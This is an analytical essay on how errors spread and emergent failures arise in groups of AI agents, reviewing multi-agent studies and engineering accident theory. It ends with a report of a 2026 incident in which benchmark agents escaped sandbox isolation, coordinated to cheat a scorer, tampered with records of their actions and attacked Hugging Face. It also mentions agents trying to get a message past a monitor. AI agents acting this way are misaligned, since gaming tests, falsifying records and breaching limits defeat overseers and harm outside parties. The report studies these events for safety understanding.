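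The main experiment also confounds an agent's position in the chain with the model used. To six decimal places, GPT-5.3's average score across all its answers equals the average for the first position, and LLaMA-3-70B's equals the average for the last position in three-agent chains. The main chains evidently always began with GPT-5.3, and the longer ones always ended with LLaMA. The fall in the score could therefore come from correction, a difference between the models, or both.

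A separate test of all six orders helps to distinguish these explanations. Chains that ended with LLaMA had final scores of 0.263 and 0.271, while those that ended with GPT-5.3 had 0.326 and 0.338, so the last model clearly affects the final score. However, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it answered first, so it did better after reading two other answers than alone. This is evidence of some real correction, but the published results for the six orders do not include the first agents' scores, and some of those chains may have got worse along the way.

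Jamshidi and colleagues also compared the three-agent chain with simpler methods. A single agent that could look up documents had a higher hallucination score than the chain, at 0.352, but was more accurate, at 0.815 compared with 0.769. A single agent without documents was also more accurate than the chain, at 0.792. The chain was therefore the worst of the three for a user who needs complete and correct answers, even though it reduced errors by the study's main measure.

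### The 17-fold "error amplification"

The widely repeated claim that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold, while a central coordinator limits this to 4.4-fold, comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). Readers could easily take this to mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent, especially since the paper's introduction describes individual mistakes that cascade to the final output.

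The two figures come from the execution traces, which record what the agents wrote and did. The paper defines them as a measure of the extra computation caused by coordination failures. It also divides a group's task failure rate by a single agent's, and puts this separate ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3.

The study's average success rates confirm that the two measures are very different. They cover 260 combinations of model, topology and benchmark.

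| Arrangement | "Error amplification" in traces | Average success | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent workers | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Mesh | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Star | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Star with some links between workers | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

A single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, so the failure rate could not have risen 17-fold. Even a group that failed on every task would have failed only 1.87 times as often.

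The 17.2 also cannot represent errors spreading from agent to agent, because the independent workers exchanged no messages and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. It does not represent the total amount of work either, since the independent workers took only 58% more turns than a single agent. When Kim and colleagues used several measures together to predict success, the trace figure had no significant effect by itself.

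These averages combine tasks with very different results. On a planning game, independent workers failed 1.9 times as often as a single agent. On financial analysis, agents arranged in a star failed 0.57 times as often as a single agent. The planning tasks had few steps, each depending on the one before, and dividing them created unnecessary work. The financial tasks had parts that agents could research separately.

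Kim and colleagues also gave groups and single agents the same total computing budget, so each agent in a group had less computation available. Agents working independently in a group may have failed more often partly because each had fewer steps to finish the task. A group's lower success rate therefore does not by itself show that errors cascaded through the group.

### Predicting spread from measurements of each agent

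Watching a whole group fail is an expensive way to find out how errors move through it. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, propose a method called REPA, which measures each agent's response to a changed input and combines the measurements to predict the response of the group. It works as follows:

1. The researchers run the same task twice, once normally and once with a planted error.
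2. Another language model, the observer, compares the two runs. For each agent, it scores how much the input changed and how much the output changed, from 0 to 1. It scores four kinds of error separately, including factual errors and irrelevance to the task.
3. A statistical fit estimates two things for each agent: how changes in earlier messages alter its input, and how changes in its input alter its output.
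4. For a new task, the researchers measure only the change at the source and multiply it through the fitted responses, in the order in which the agents act.

With only one kind of error, the last step is simple arithmetic. Suppose agent A passes on 80% of a change to agents B and C. B passes on half of what it receives and C a quarter, and agent D reads both and passes on 60% of their sum. The final change is

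0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.36,

so the group attenuates the original change to about a third. With four kinds of error, matrices replace the single numbers, because a factual error in the input may also make the output less relevant. If agents exchange several rounds of messages, REPA treats each turn as a separate step, so a loop becomes a longer chain.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on three of Alibaba's Qwen models and six workflows, including chains, debates and meshes. They measured how well it ranked the test conditions by how much the final output changed. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for no relationship, averaged 0.84. A regression that predicted the change in the final output directly from the change at the source averaged 0.47, so knowing how the agents respond and connect improves the ranking considerably.

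REPA did much less well at predicting the size of the change. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the direct regression. On photosynthesis questions in a broader test, it ranked the conditions well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its predictions of the size of the change were off by an average of 0.39. An operator could use REPA to decide which of two workflows to test first, but could not rely on it to show that a planted error would have only a small effect.

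REPA also predicts how much the content changes rather than whether the task fails. A false name may ruin the answer by altering one word, while a rewording that changes many words may be harmless. The observer in the main prediction tests was not fully blind, because it received information about which error the researchers had planted, with an instruction not to treat it as evidence.

The fitted responses may not transfer to other systems. Yu and colleagues measured each agent inside a fixed workflow and fitted its responses separately for that workflow. They did not test whether these measurements would predict the same agent's behavior in another workflow. They also used models from a single family, and did not study agents that choose their own tools or change who talks to whom. The method assumes that a larger change in an agent's input never leads to a smaller change in its output,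 but a real agent might accept a payment that is 5% too high and question one that is ten times too high.

The researchers also tried a related method for finding a faulty agent. They disabled one agent so that it produced only a placeholder, then looked for the agent whose output had deteriorated by more than its inputs could explain. This located the fault 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that ignored what each agent had received. In a separate repair test, restoring the original instructions of only the agent the method selected raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.31, close to the undamaged group's 0.32. A placeholder is much easier to spot than a plausible wrong amount, so the payment agents would be a harder test.

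### What decides between amplification and correction

The same agents can increase or reduce the share of wrong answers, depending on how large it is at the start. If each agent in a chain corrects 40% of the wrong answers it receives and makes 5% of the correct ones wrong, the error rate falls along the chain when it starts above about 11% and rises when it starts below that.

| | Chain that starts with many errors | Chain that starts with few errors |
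|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from the first agent | 42% | 2% |
| From the second agent | 28% | 6% |
| From the third agent | 20% | 8% |
| After many agents | 11% | 11% |

Both chains approach the same level, one from above and the other from below. Jamshidi and colleagues propose a similar rule, in which the hallucination score settles at a fixed level if each agent carries over only part of the previous score. In their experiments, the first agents made many errors that later agents could correct. A planted claim starts with only one agent, so the number of agents holding it can rise much more than it can fall. The two sets of experiments could therefore produce opposite results even if their agents behaved similarly.

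The share of wrong answers at which such a chain settles depends on how often agents correct errors. If they corrected only 5% of wrong answers instead of 40%, half the answers would eventually be wrong.

To correct an error, an agent usually needs information from outside the mistaken message. In the hallucination study, each model had probably learned about DNA and photosynthesis in training, and could notice when an earlier answer contradicted that knowledge. The agents that received the outdated notice about a data source had no such background knowledge. Xie and colleagues' self-review had the same weakness, because an agent gets no new information by rereading its own message.

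Yu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for this. When they planted an error in the input that all the agents shared, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When they planted it in one agent's input and gave the others the correct version, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. Some of the difference may arise because a single agent has limited influence on the final answer, but the other agents also had the facts they needed to disagree.

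Cross-checking has a similar effect. Kim and colleagues found that groups in which a hub or other agents checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent. The reduction reached 31.4% in financial analysis, where figures are relatively easy to check. Independent workers made 4.6% more errors than a single agent. More communication did not always help. In the star with extra links between workers, 12.4% of errors involved coordination failures such as misread messages, compared with 1.8% in the plain star.

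An agent that has the right information can still go wrong if it defers to a confident message. The claims that succeeded when presented as company policy had mostly failed as plain statements, even though the agents had the same evidence in both cases. A system can reduce this deference by checking claims even when a message says they are "verified". The test without blocking showed that the system also needs the authority to stop a message.

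The easiest way to improve the payment agents would be to send the second agent the invoice along with the summary, and let it refuse to pay if the two don't match. It could then catch an amount the first agent had copied wrongly, but it might still miss the misread dollar sign if both agents run on the same model.

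## What makes a failure emergent

In most of the experiments on spreading errors, someone could trace the failure to an agent that started with a false claim. Some failures have no such origin. Suppose the German company runs two ordinary programs on its bank account, each of which acts once an hour. One moves anything above 50,000 euros into savings, to minimize idle money. The other tops the account up to 60,000 euros whenever the balance is lower, to prevent shortfalls. Either program alone would make one transfer and stop, but together they make 48 transfers a day, moving the same 10,000 euros back and forth, and the bank charges a fee for each one.

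Neither transfer program has a bug or gives the other a wrong figure. Many people would call this failure emergent, but the word has at least three meanings, and the failure fits only two of them.

| Meaning of "emergent" | Do the transfer programs fit? |
|---|---|
| Nobody designed it in | Yes, nobody wanted the loop |
| It does not show in any part alone | Yes, each program stops after one transfer |
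| Nobody could predict it, even with full knowledge of the parts | No, anyone who reads the two rules side by side can see the loop |

The philosopher Mark Bedau made unpredictability precise in *Weak Emergence* (1997). A property is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts, their rules and the outside conditions, but people can derive it only by simulating the system step by step. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. Although these rules determine everything that happens on the grid, people learned by running them that one pattern of five live cells keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down.

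A more radical view holds that some properties do not follow from the parts at all, but no known software failure requires this explanation. The British Emergentists defended the view, and *Emergent Misbehavior* (Rushby, 2013) links their decline to the arrival of quantum mechanics, which explained chemical properties they had thought inexplicable.

Engineers usually use "emergent" more loosely. In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006), Mogul applies it to unexpected behaviour in systems that is "not easily predictable from the behavior of their components". The paper's classes of misbehaviour include unwanted oscillation, as in the transfer programs, and deadlock, in which each component waits for another to act first.

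When comparing agents with conventional software, it is most useful to call a failure emergent if it does not appear in any part alone. Defining emergent failures as those nobody designed in would include every bug, even a mistyped exchange rate. Unpredictability does not separate groups of agents from single agents, because nobody can work out what a language model will write without running it. By that definition, even one chatbot's answer would count as weakly emergent.

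"Alone" still needs a definition. If an agent passes all its tests and then goes wrong on a message that only another agent would send, the failure may be emergent, or the tests may have been too narrow. A stricter test settles such cases by having a reviewer judge each part separately, using only that part's instructions, everything it received and everything it did. If the reviewer finds no mistake in any part, the failure is strictly emergent. The transfer loop meets this standard. The misread dollar sign does not, because a reviewer with the invoice and the summary could object that the agent had guessed.

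### Emergence without chance or cascades

The transfer programs are deterministic, so they will repeat their loop every time. Adding randomness was even the remedy for one well-known network failure. Floyd and Jacobson (1994) studied routers, which direct internet traffic and regularly send one another updates. Each router restarted the timer for its next update only after it had finished processing updates. When two routers happened to send at about the same time, each had to process the other's update first, so both restarted their timers together. More routers joined them over time, until the whole group sent updates at once and delayed or lost ordinary traffic. Floyd and Jacobson recommended adding a large random delay to each timer.

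Emergence does not require a cascade either. In the transfer loop, no failure spreads because neither program ever fails. The wrong exchange rate did spread, to the bank and the cash forecast, but it was not emergent because it came from one plainly faulty row in a table. A retry storm can be both emergent and cascading, since it spreads from service to service even though it is sensible for each program to resend an unanswered request.

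### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of accidents that arise from interaction, starting from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left their valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve then opened to lower the reactor's pressure and stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it had closed. The operators thought the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

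In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that operators did not plan and cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that there is little time or slack to stop one event from leading to the next. Perrow considered dams tightly coupled but simple in their interactions, universities complex but loosely coupled, and nuclear plants both complex and tightly coupled.

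Combining complex interactions with tight coupling causes trouble because the two call for opposite kinds of organisation. Complex interactions require people on the spot who can investigate and improvise, while tight coupling requires rehearsed responses under central control. Perrow thought no organisation could provide both. He called the resulting accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, though he considered them rare.

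On this theory, a new safety device can make matters worse by adding interactions. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) applies similar reasoning to companies that let AI agents respond first when a computing service fails. Hochstein, an experienced engineer, forecasts that agents will fix many problems but eventually meet one that they make worse. Engineers would then have to understand both the original failure and the agents' attempted repairs, perhaps while the agents were still making changes.

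Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, objected that some organisations run dangerous operations for years with very few serious accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power. On carriers, officers followed the formal hierarchy in quiet periods, but when the pace rose, authority shifted to whoever had the relevant expertise. Constant training let crews combine central rules with improvisation, which Perrow had thought impossible.

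In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. He described so many near-accidents that the absence of a catastrophe seemed partly due to luck. A good safety record is therefore weak evidence against Perrow's theory when the accidents are very rare.

A more serious difficulty is that Perrow had no way to measure complexity or coupling and placed industries on a chart by personal judgement. Anyone who already knows that a plant had a strange accident can call the plant complex, so the theory is hard to refute. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins called the concepts vague and questioned whether Three Mile Island was a good example of the theory. A similar valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio in 1977, and operators there had also reduced the emergency cooling, but the lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.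 That communication failure explains much of the accident without Perrow's theory. It may be possible to measure complexity within one industry, however. Frederick Wolf (2001) devised a complexity index for refineries and found that more complex refineries had more accidental releases of hazardous materials.

No comparable index exists for groups of agents. But an operator can loosen coupling without measuring it. If the operator holds the payment agents' orders for a day before the bank executes them, someone has time to notice the wrong amount. Complexity is harder to reduce, especially when agents affect one another through shared documents that nobody thought of as links between them.

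### The Mars Polar Lander

Perrow's accidents begin with several component failures that combine. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes accidents in which no component fails at all, because each meets its specification. Leveson's best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft that disappeared during its descent in December 1999. It sent no data on the way down, but investigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, judged this to be the most probable sequence:

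1. About 1,500 metres above the surface, the lander unfolded its legs. The jolt made a sensor briefly signal that a leg had touched the ground.
2. The software stored the signal.
3. At 40 metres, the software began to act on touchdown signals, found the stored one and shut off the engines.
4. The lander fell the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, roughly nine times the intended speed.

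Engineers knew that unfolding the legs could produce false signals, but the programmers' requirements did not mention these signals, so the software met its requirements. A reviewer who looked only at the legs or only at the software would have found nothing wrong.

The accident was nevertheless predictable. A requirement for the whole lander prohibited using the touchdown data until the lander was just above the surface, but engineers did not carry the purpose of that requirement over into the software requirements. The team had also tested how the legs unfolded, but with the sensors wired incorrectly, and did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring. The fault was in the specification, in the terms used by Avižienis and colleagues.

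Leveson concluded that safety is a property of a whole system, not of its components, and later built the hazard-analysis method STPA on this idea. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents and argues that checks on each component cannot replace checks on the system.

### Whether safe agents make a safe system

The Gradient Institute's warning that safe agents may not form a safe collection comes from Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They apply it even to agents that one organisation configures and oversees. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, make a similar claim about alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. The argument has three steps:

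1. People test the safety of agents one at a time.
2. Interaction puts agents in situations that those tests do not include.
3. Therefore, the tests do not cover the system that the agents form.

The first premise describes a habit that operators can change. Bisconti and colleagues say that most current safeguards assume one model answering one user. Reid and colleagues recommend simulating the whole group of agents and then exposing it to real work in stages. The premise no longer holds for an operator who does this, although the simulation may omit something important.

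How often the second premise is true depends on how broad the tests are. Agents influence each other mostly through text, and a tester can write that text. An agent that had passed a test with plainly stated false claims would still have been misled when Xie and colleagues presented the claims as company policy, but a better single-agent test could have included both versions. The practical obstacle is the number of combinations. If each of ten agents can be in any of five relevant conditions, testing them separately takes 50 tests, but the group has 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, joint conditions. Many will be equivalent, but nobody knows in advance which.

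Even a perfect test of each part would miss some failures. The program that moves money into savings and the program that moves it back each behave correctly at every possible balance, but together they cause harm.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it establishes only that evidence of safety is missing, not that the system is unsafe. A group can even be safer than its members, as when agents with correct information resist one agent's mistake. The argument applies to conventional programs too. Engineers can sometimes supply the missing evidence by writing down what each part assumes about the others and checking that the others comply. The savings program, for example, assumes that nothing will refill the account in response. It is much harder to list what a language-model agent assumes, or to guarantee what the other agents will write.

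Bisconti and colleagues define an emergent systemic risk as one that arises from interaction, that evaluations of single models cannot reveal, and that reduces safety, reliability or accountability. However, their list of risks includes sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), which researchers routinely find in single models. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with many of the same authors, corrects this by separating risks that arise between agents from those that arise between one agent and its tools or surroundings. The earlier paper describes its framework as conceptual, with experiments still to come.

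### Whether "emergent" only means "unmeasured"

A sceptic might say that people call a failure emergent when nobody measured the right thing. Rushby's account gives this objection some support, since a property counts as emergent until someone explains it. Rushby asks whether failures in complex systems are emergent "or just unexpected" and answers that they are probably just unexpected, but adds that in sufficiently complicated systems it may still help to treat them as different in kind.

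REPA also supports the sceptic, because it used measurements of each agent to successfully rank how strongly planted errors would affect a group. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one case study in which criticism from other agents wiped out a minority view, and another in which later agents in a chain gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found real evidence. According to the paper, it is also feasible to predict such failures from a written description of how the agents work together, though this is an expectation based on a small experiment.

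These results are good evidence against the idea that failures in groups of agents are unpredictable in principle. Interaction still matters, because REPA relied on information about how the agents were connected and on measurements of each agent's response inside the working group. A failure that can be explained may also not be visible in the parts. The transfer loop is easy to explain, but testing the two programs separately would not reveal it.

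Pierucci and colleagues suggest a way to explain a failure instead of only labelling it emergent. Researchers write down the interaction rules they suspect, build a small group of agents that follows them, and see whether the failure appears. They then change one feature at a time, such as who sees which messages, who acts first or what the agents remember. If the failure disappears, that feature probably helps cause it. Pierucci and colleagues used this approach to study herding on a simulated news feed, separately varying how many likes a post showed and where it appeared.

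The sceptic is therefore right to ask for more detail, because calling a failure emergent is informative only if the speaker also says which tests of the individual parts missed it.

### Fifteen staged scenarios

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest experimental study of the subject. It tests agents in 15 small scenarios where they trade, share resources, pass on information or make a joint decision, with a criterion for failure in each. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all well behind current models. Most conditions had three to ten runs.

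The last column of the table applies the strict test to the published designs. Some of these judgements are debatable.

| Scenario | Result | Would a reviewer of one agent find a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Three sellers set prices for ten rounds | Prices rose or stayed high in 4 of 15 runs | No |
| Three agents queue for a cheap processor | The first moved the third ahead of the second in 4 of 6 runs | No |
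| Three agents choose among necessary tasks | With two badly paid tasks, all 3 runs failed | No |
| Five agents share a server | Their requests exceeded its capacity under all three sets of instructions | No |
| Agents with conflicting customs plan a festival | Only 1 of 3 runs reached the agreement threshold, but all 3 did with a mediator | No |
| One agent tells another what is on a map | 72 of 128 reports were false | Yes |
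| Medical agents hear from a mistaken senior doctor | They chose the wrong treatment in 0 of 10 runs, or 10 of 10 after reading that the doctor was highly experienced | Yes |
| Trading agents have mistaken orders to hold a share | Only 1 of 12 runs changed course early | Yes |
| Travel and trading agents get ambiguous requests | No agent asked for clarification | Yes |
| One agent divides a report among three others | All 18 runs had some duplicated work | Yes |
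| An idle warehouse agent can take over another's job | Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9 of 10 runs, GPT-4o-mini in none | Yes |
| Seven agents citing popular news outnumber three careful checkers | The final verdict was wrong in 6 of 10 runs | Unclear |
| Three agents turn a technical report into an advertisement | Distortion averaged 5.7 to 7.3 on a scale from 1 to 10 | Unclear |
| A seller learns the buyer's maximum price | The seller took up to 68% of the available gain | Unclear |
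| Two agents try to get a number past a monitor | They never succeeded in 10 runs | It did not happen |

By this count, five of the 15 scenarios produced strictly emergent failures, in which the group did badly even though no agent made an obvious mistake, given its instructions.

The researchers' rules often made the bad outcome likely, so even these five do not show that groups of language models fail in mysterious ways. For example, the server has 20 units of computing power per round, and each agent may request between two and eight. If the requests total more than 20, the server multiplies each request by (20 ÷ total)².

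| Requests | What each agent receives |
|---|---|
| All five ask for 4 | 4 |
| One asks for 8, the others for 4 | 5.6 for the one, 2.8 for each of the others |
| All five ask for 8 | 2 |

An agent gets more by asking for more, whatever the others do. Anyone who studies the formula can predict that self-interested agents will overload the server, whether or not they are language models. Instructions to put the system first reduced the overload but did not eliminate it.

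The processor queue has a stranger flaw, because Huang and colleagues count as a failure the outcome in which the most agents finish. Each of the three agents needs six hours for the first stage of its job and four for the second, and it can afford the second stage only during the 20 cheap hours. If the agents keep to their original order, the three first stages take 18 hours, which leaves too little time for any second stage, so nobody finishes. If the first and third agents help each other ahead, both finish in exactly 20 hours, and no order would let all three finish in that time. The researchers call this a failure because the second agent loses out. When they charged $80 for moving another agent up the queue, they recorded fewer failures of this kind, but typically only one agent finished.

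The price experiment is more interesting because its instructions never mentioned collusion. The sellers had a reason to undercut one another, since the cheapest took the whole sale. Prices were high or rising in four runs, and in three of those the researchers had given the sellers a patient, long-term character. This did not happen in any of the five runs where the sellers got only general advice to value long-term returns. With so few runs, these differences could easily be due to chance.

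Testing whether a failure comes from interaction requires a comparison with a single agent, and only the tests of ambiguous requests included one. GPT-4o always asked for clarification when it received such a request directly, but never as part of a group. In one case, the first agent chose one of the many towns called Springfield without asking. Huang and colleagues suggest that joining a group suppresses the model's ability to ask. But the first agent had read only the user's message, so no other agent's message can have influenced it. Its assigned role is a likelier cause. A fairer comparison would give a single agent the same role.

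The medical scenario also depends on instructions. The mistaken doctor gave the same advice in both conditions, and the researchers changed only what they told the last two agents about the doctor's experience. The last agent could read a correct plan based on medical guidelines but chose the wrong one. Someone reviewing that agent alone would notice the error. The failure matters for safety because one phrase disabled two checks, but testers could have found the weakness by sending the last agent the same messages.

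### What ordinary runs reveal

Staged scenarios cannot show how common emergent failures are. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known attempt to classify failures in ordinary runs. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor*, MAST sorts failures from 1,642 recorded runs into 14 types. The runs came from seven software frameworks and used older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

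| Group of failures | Typical examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent repeats steps, disobeys the task or does not know when to stop | 44% |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent fails to ask for clarification, drifts off the task or does something other than what it had reasoned | 32% |
| Verification | The group stops too early or checks its work badly | 24% |

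A single agent can make most of these mistakes, including a mismatch between its reasoning and its action. That mismatch is the most common type in the misalignment group and accounts for 13% of all failures. Only two of the 14 types require a second agent by definition: withholding information from another agent and ignoring what another agent says. Together they make up about 3% of failures. A reviewer could notice even these in one agent's record, so MAST contains no clear example of a strictly emergent failure.

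The method may partly explain this, because MAST's labels mostly describe something an agent did wrong, and an annotator who looks for a faulty step will usually find one. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure may have several plausible origins, because each agent's actions depend on the others', and uses labels from several experts for each run. Disagreement among the experts might reveal failures that can't be attributed to a single agent.

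Most of MAST's labels also come from a language model acting as a judge. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that such judges can disagree about the cause of a failure even when given the same answer and definitions. A label also does not show that the mistake caused the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models and found incorrect checking in 94% of GPT-OSS-120B's failed runs but also in 50% of its successful ones. Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones, so repetition may often be a harmless part of exploring a problem.

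A larger collection of failed runs also suggests that failures specific to groups are uncommon, at least on the tasks researchers use. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types. A random sample of 50 runs contained about 81% of the types. Poor sharing of information, sycophancy and refusal to revise a view after disagreement were among the rarest types, so an operator who examined only a few dozen failures could easily miss all three.

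These collections mostly cover agents that work for one user on one task. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that act for different people and keep private information. Some of the failures in MAST, such as losing a shared conversation history, cannot occur in that setting, but it has other failures of its own. The same act may be faithful to one person and a failure for another. For example, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent may miss a deal that both clients would have accepted because each kept its client's limit secret, as instructed, and a reviewer who examined either agent alone would find that it had done its job.

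## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a test of the concept

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep each one isolated from the others. Nobody had told them to work together or to attack another company. Collections of ordinary failed runs contain few failures that require a group of agents, so this incident is a much stronger test of whether large groups fail in ways that individual agents do not.

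OpenAI published its account on 26 August in a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published the results of an outside investigation the same day, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The "beliefs" and "motives" that these accounts attribute to the models come from the reasoning the models wrote before acting.

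### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate contain just over 90% of the activity on the agents' main message board between 7 and 13 July. Their counts of agents and messages are therefore fairly reliable.

Their explanations are less certain. They could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%. It made errors that they sometimes took a long time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, and a test of emergence depends on judging this accurately.

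OpenAI chose the dates and agreed to the list of questions, which left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked, and what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It could also redact any non-public information, though the investigators report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. They took no payment, but they admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting decisions. OpenAI's own account warrants at least as much caution, since the company has an interest in presenting the incident as exceptional.

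### From one request to 1,200 agents

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a specified weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the weakness does not lead to the flag. The benchmark's designers estimated that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI found 198 tasks (22%) that none of its models had ever solved.

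OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, computing environments meant to contain whatever runs inside them. Some agents had large enough budgets to run for days. All the sandboxes could access a shared service for installing software, and agents discovered they could leave text there for others to read.

At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

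The branching model fits this epidemic-like growth poorly. Agents often found the board while looking for a way to cheat, without any other agent contacting them. Many also came from new batches that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. The number of newcomers therefore doesn't measure how many agents each participant recruited.

The participants were also not typical. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the 1,200 were at most 6% of the agents. The 198 unsolved tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board, and agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join.

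Within hours, the agents found a way to work out the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and received full marks. But the benchmark's paper describes a further check on whether an agent used the specified weakness, and the agents wrongly believed OpenAI had included this check. They spent the next few days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, partly by tampering with records of their actions.

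The false belief spread through the board, but agents could also have formed it by reading the paper themselves, so it is unclear how much of its spread was a cascade. The belief was also hard to correct because the scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped running.

### Coordinators, conventions and sacrifices

About ten hours after the first message, the agent that had started the board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent became the main coordinator of the research into cheating. It sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July, about 5% by 11 July, and roughly 10% over its active periods. These shares are approximate because the investigators combined two methods of counting assignments.

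Agents that received assignments from the coordinator often delegated parts of them to others. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had at some point received work from the coordinator, directly or through another agent. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%. The coordinator thus influenced a large minority of the agents, but most assignments came from elsewhere.

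The agents also developed conventions that nobody had designed. One created a personal mailbox on the evening of 9 July, but no other agent used it. About five hours later, another agent created one, apparently independently, and this time others wrote to it and copied the convention. Agents also claimed ownership of jobs, asked others to hold off, and vetoed proposals. These conventions worked unevenly. For example, one agent announced a risky plan and allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead.

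Mistaken ideas could spread or die out on the board, as they did in the laboratory experiments. When some agents' environments restarted without explanation, others first blamed a memory shortage, but they dropped this theory after agents reported restarts without one. Later, an agent used the interval between two waves of restarts to predict a third. It persuaded others to bring their plans forward, but no wave came at the predicted time.

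Some agents risked their own tasks to get information for the group. An agent working alone could not learn from how the scorer handled its answer, because it would no longer be running by then. The board let an agent arrange for some of this information to reach others that were still running. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers for such experiments, especially among agents with little budget left. One volunteer's submission revealed part of the command that started the scorer.

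This was not always much of a sacrifice, because many volunteers believed they had already ruined their own chances by seeing the flag. The agent that first proposed the experiments cancelled its own experiment minutes before submitting it, because it judged the risk to its task too high. Another agreed to an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. A fellow agent pressed it to keep its promise for the sake of hundreds of others. The agent that had tried to delay ended its reasoning in favour of going ahead, but the investigators did not confirm that it went ahead.

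### The rush to join, and the decline

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this research. Early on 11 July, one agent obtained private data from the company's servers, and another posted a method that the rest could reuse. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, the share taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%, although some may have taken part only briefly. By the afternoon, about 60% of all messages and files concerned the attack.

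GPT-5.6 Sol searched the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and listed their apparent motives. An agent could have several.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or computing resources for shared use | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
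| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they saw a possible use for the attack, and relatively few joined because another agent had given them a task. A group can act together in this way without a leader if its members have the same goal and receive the same information.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same time. They included all eleven that the analysis identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply.

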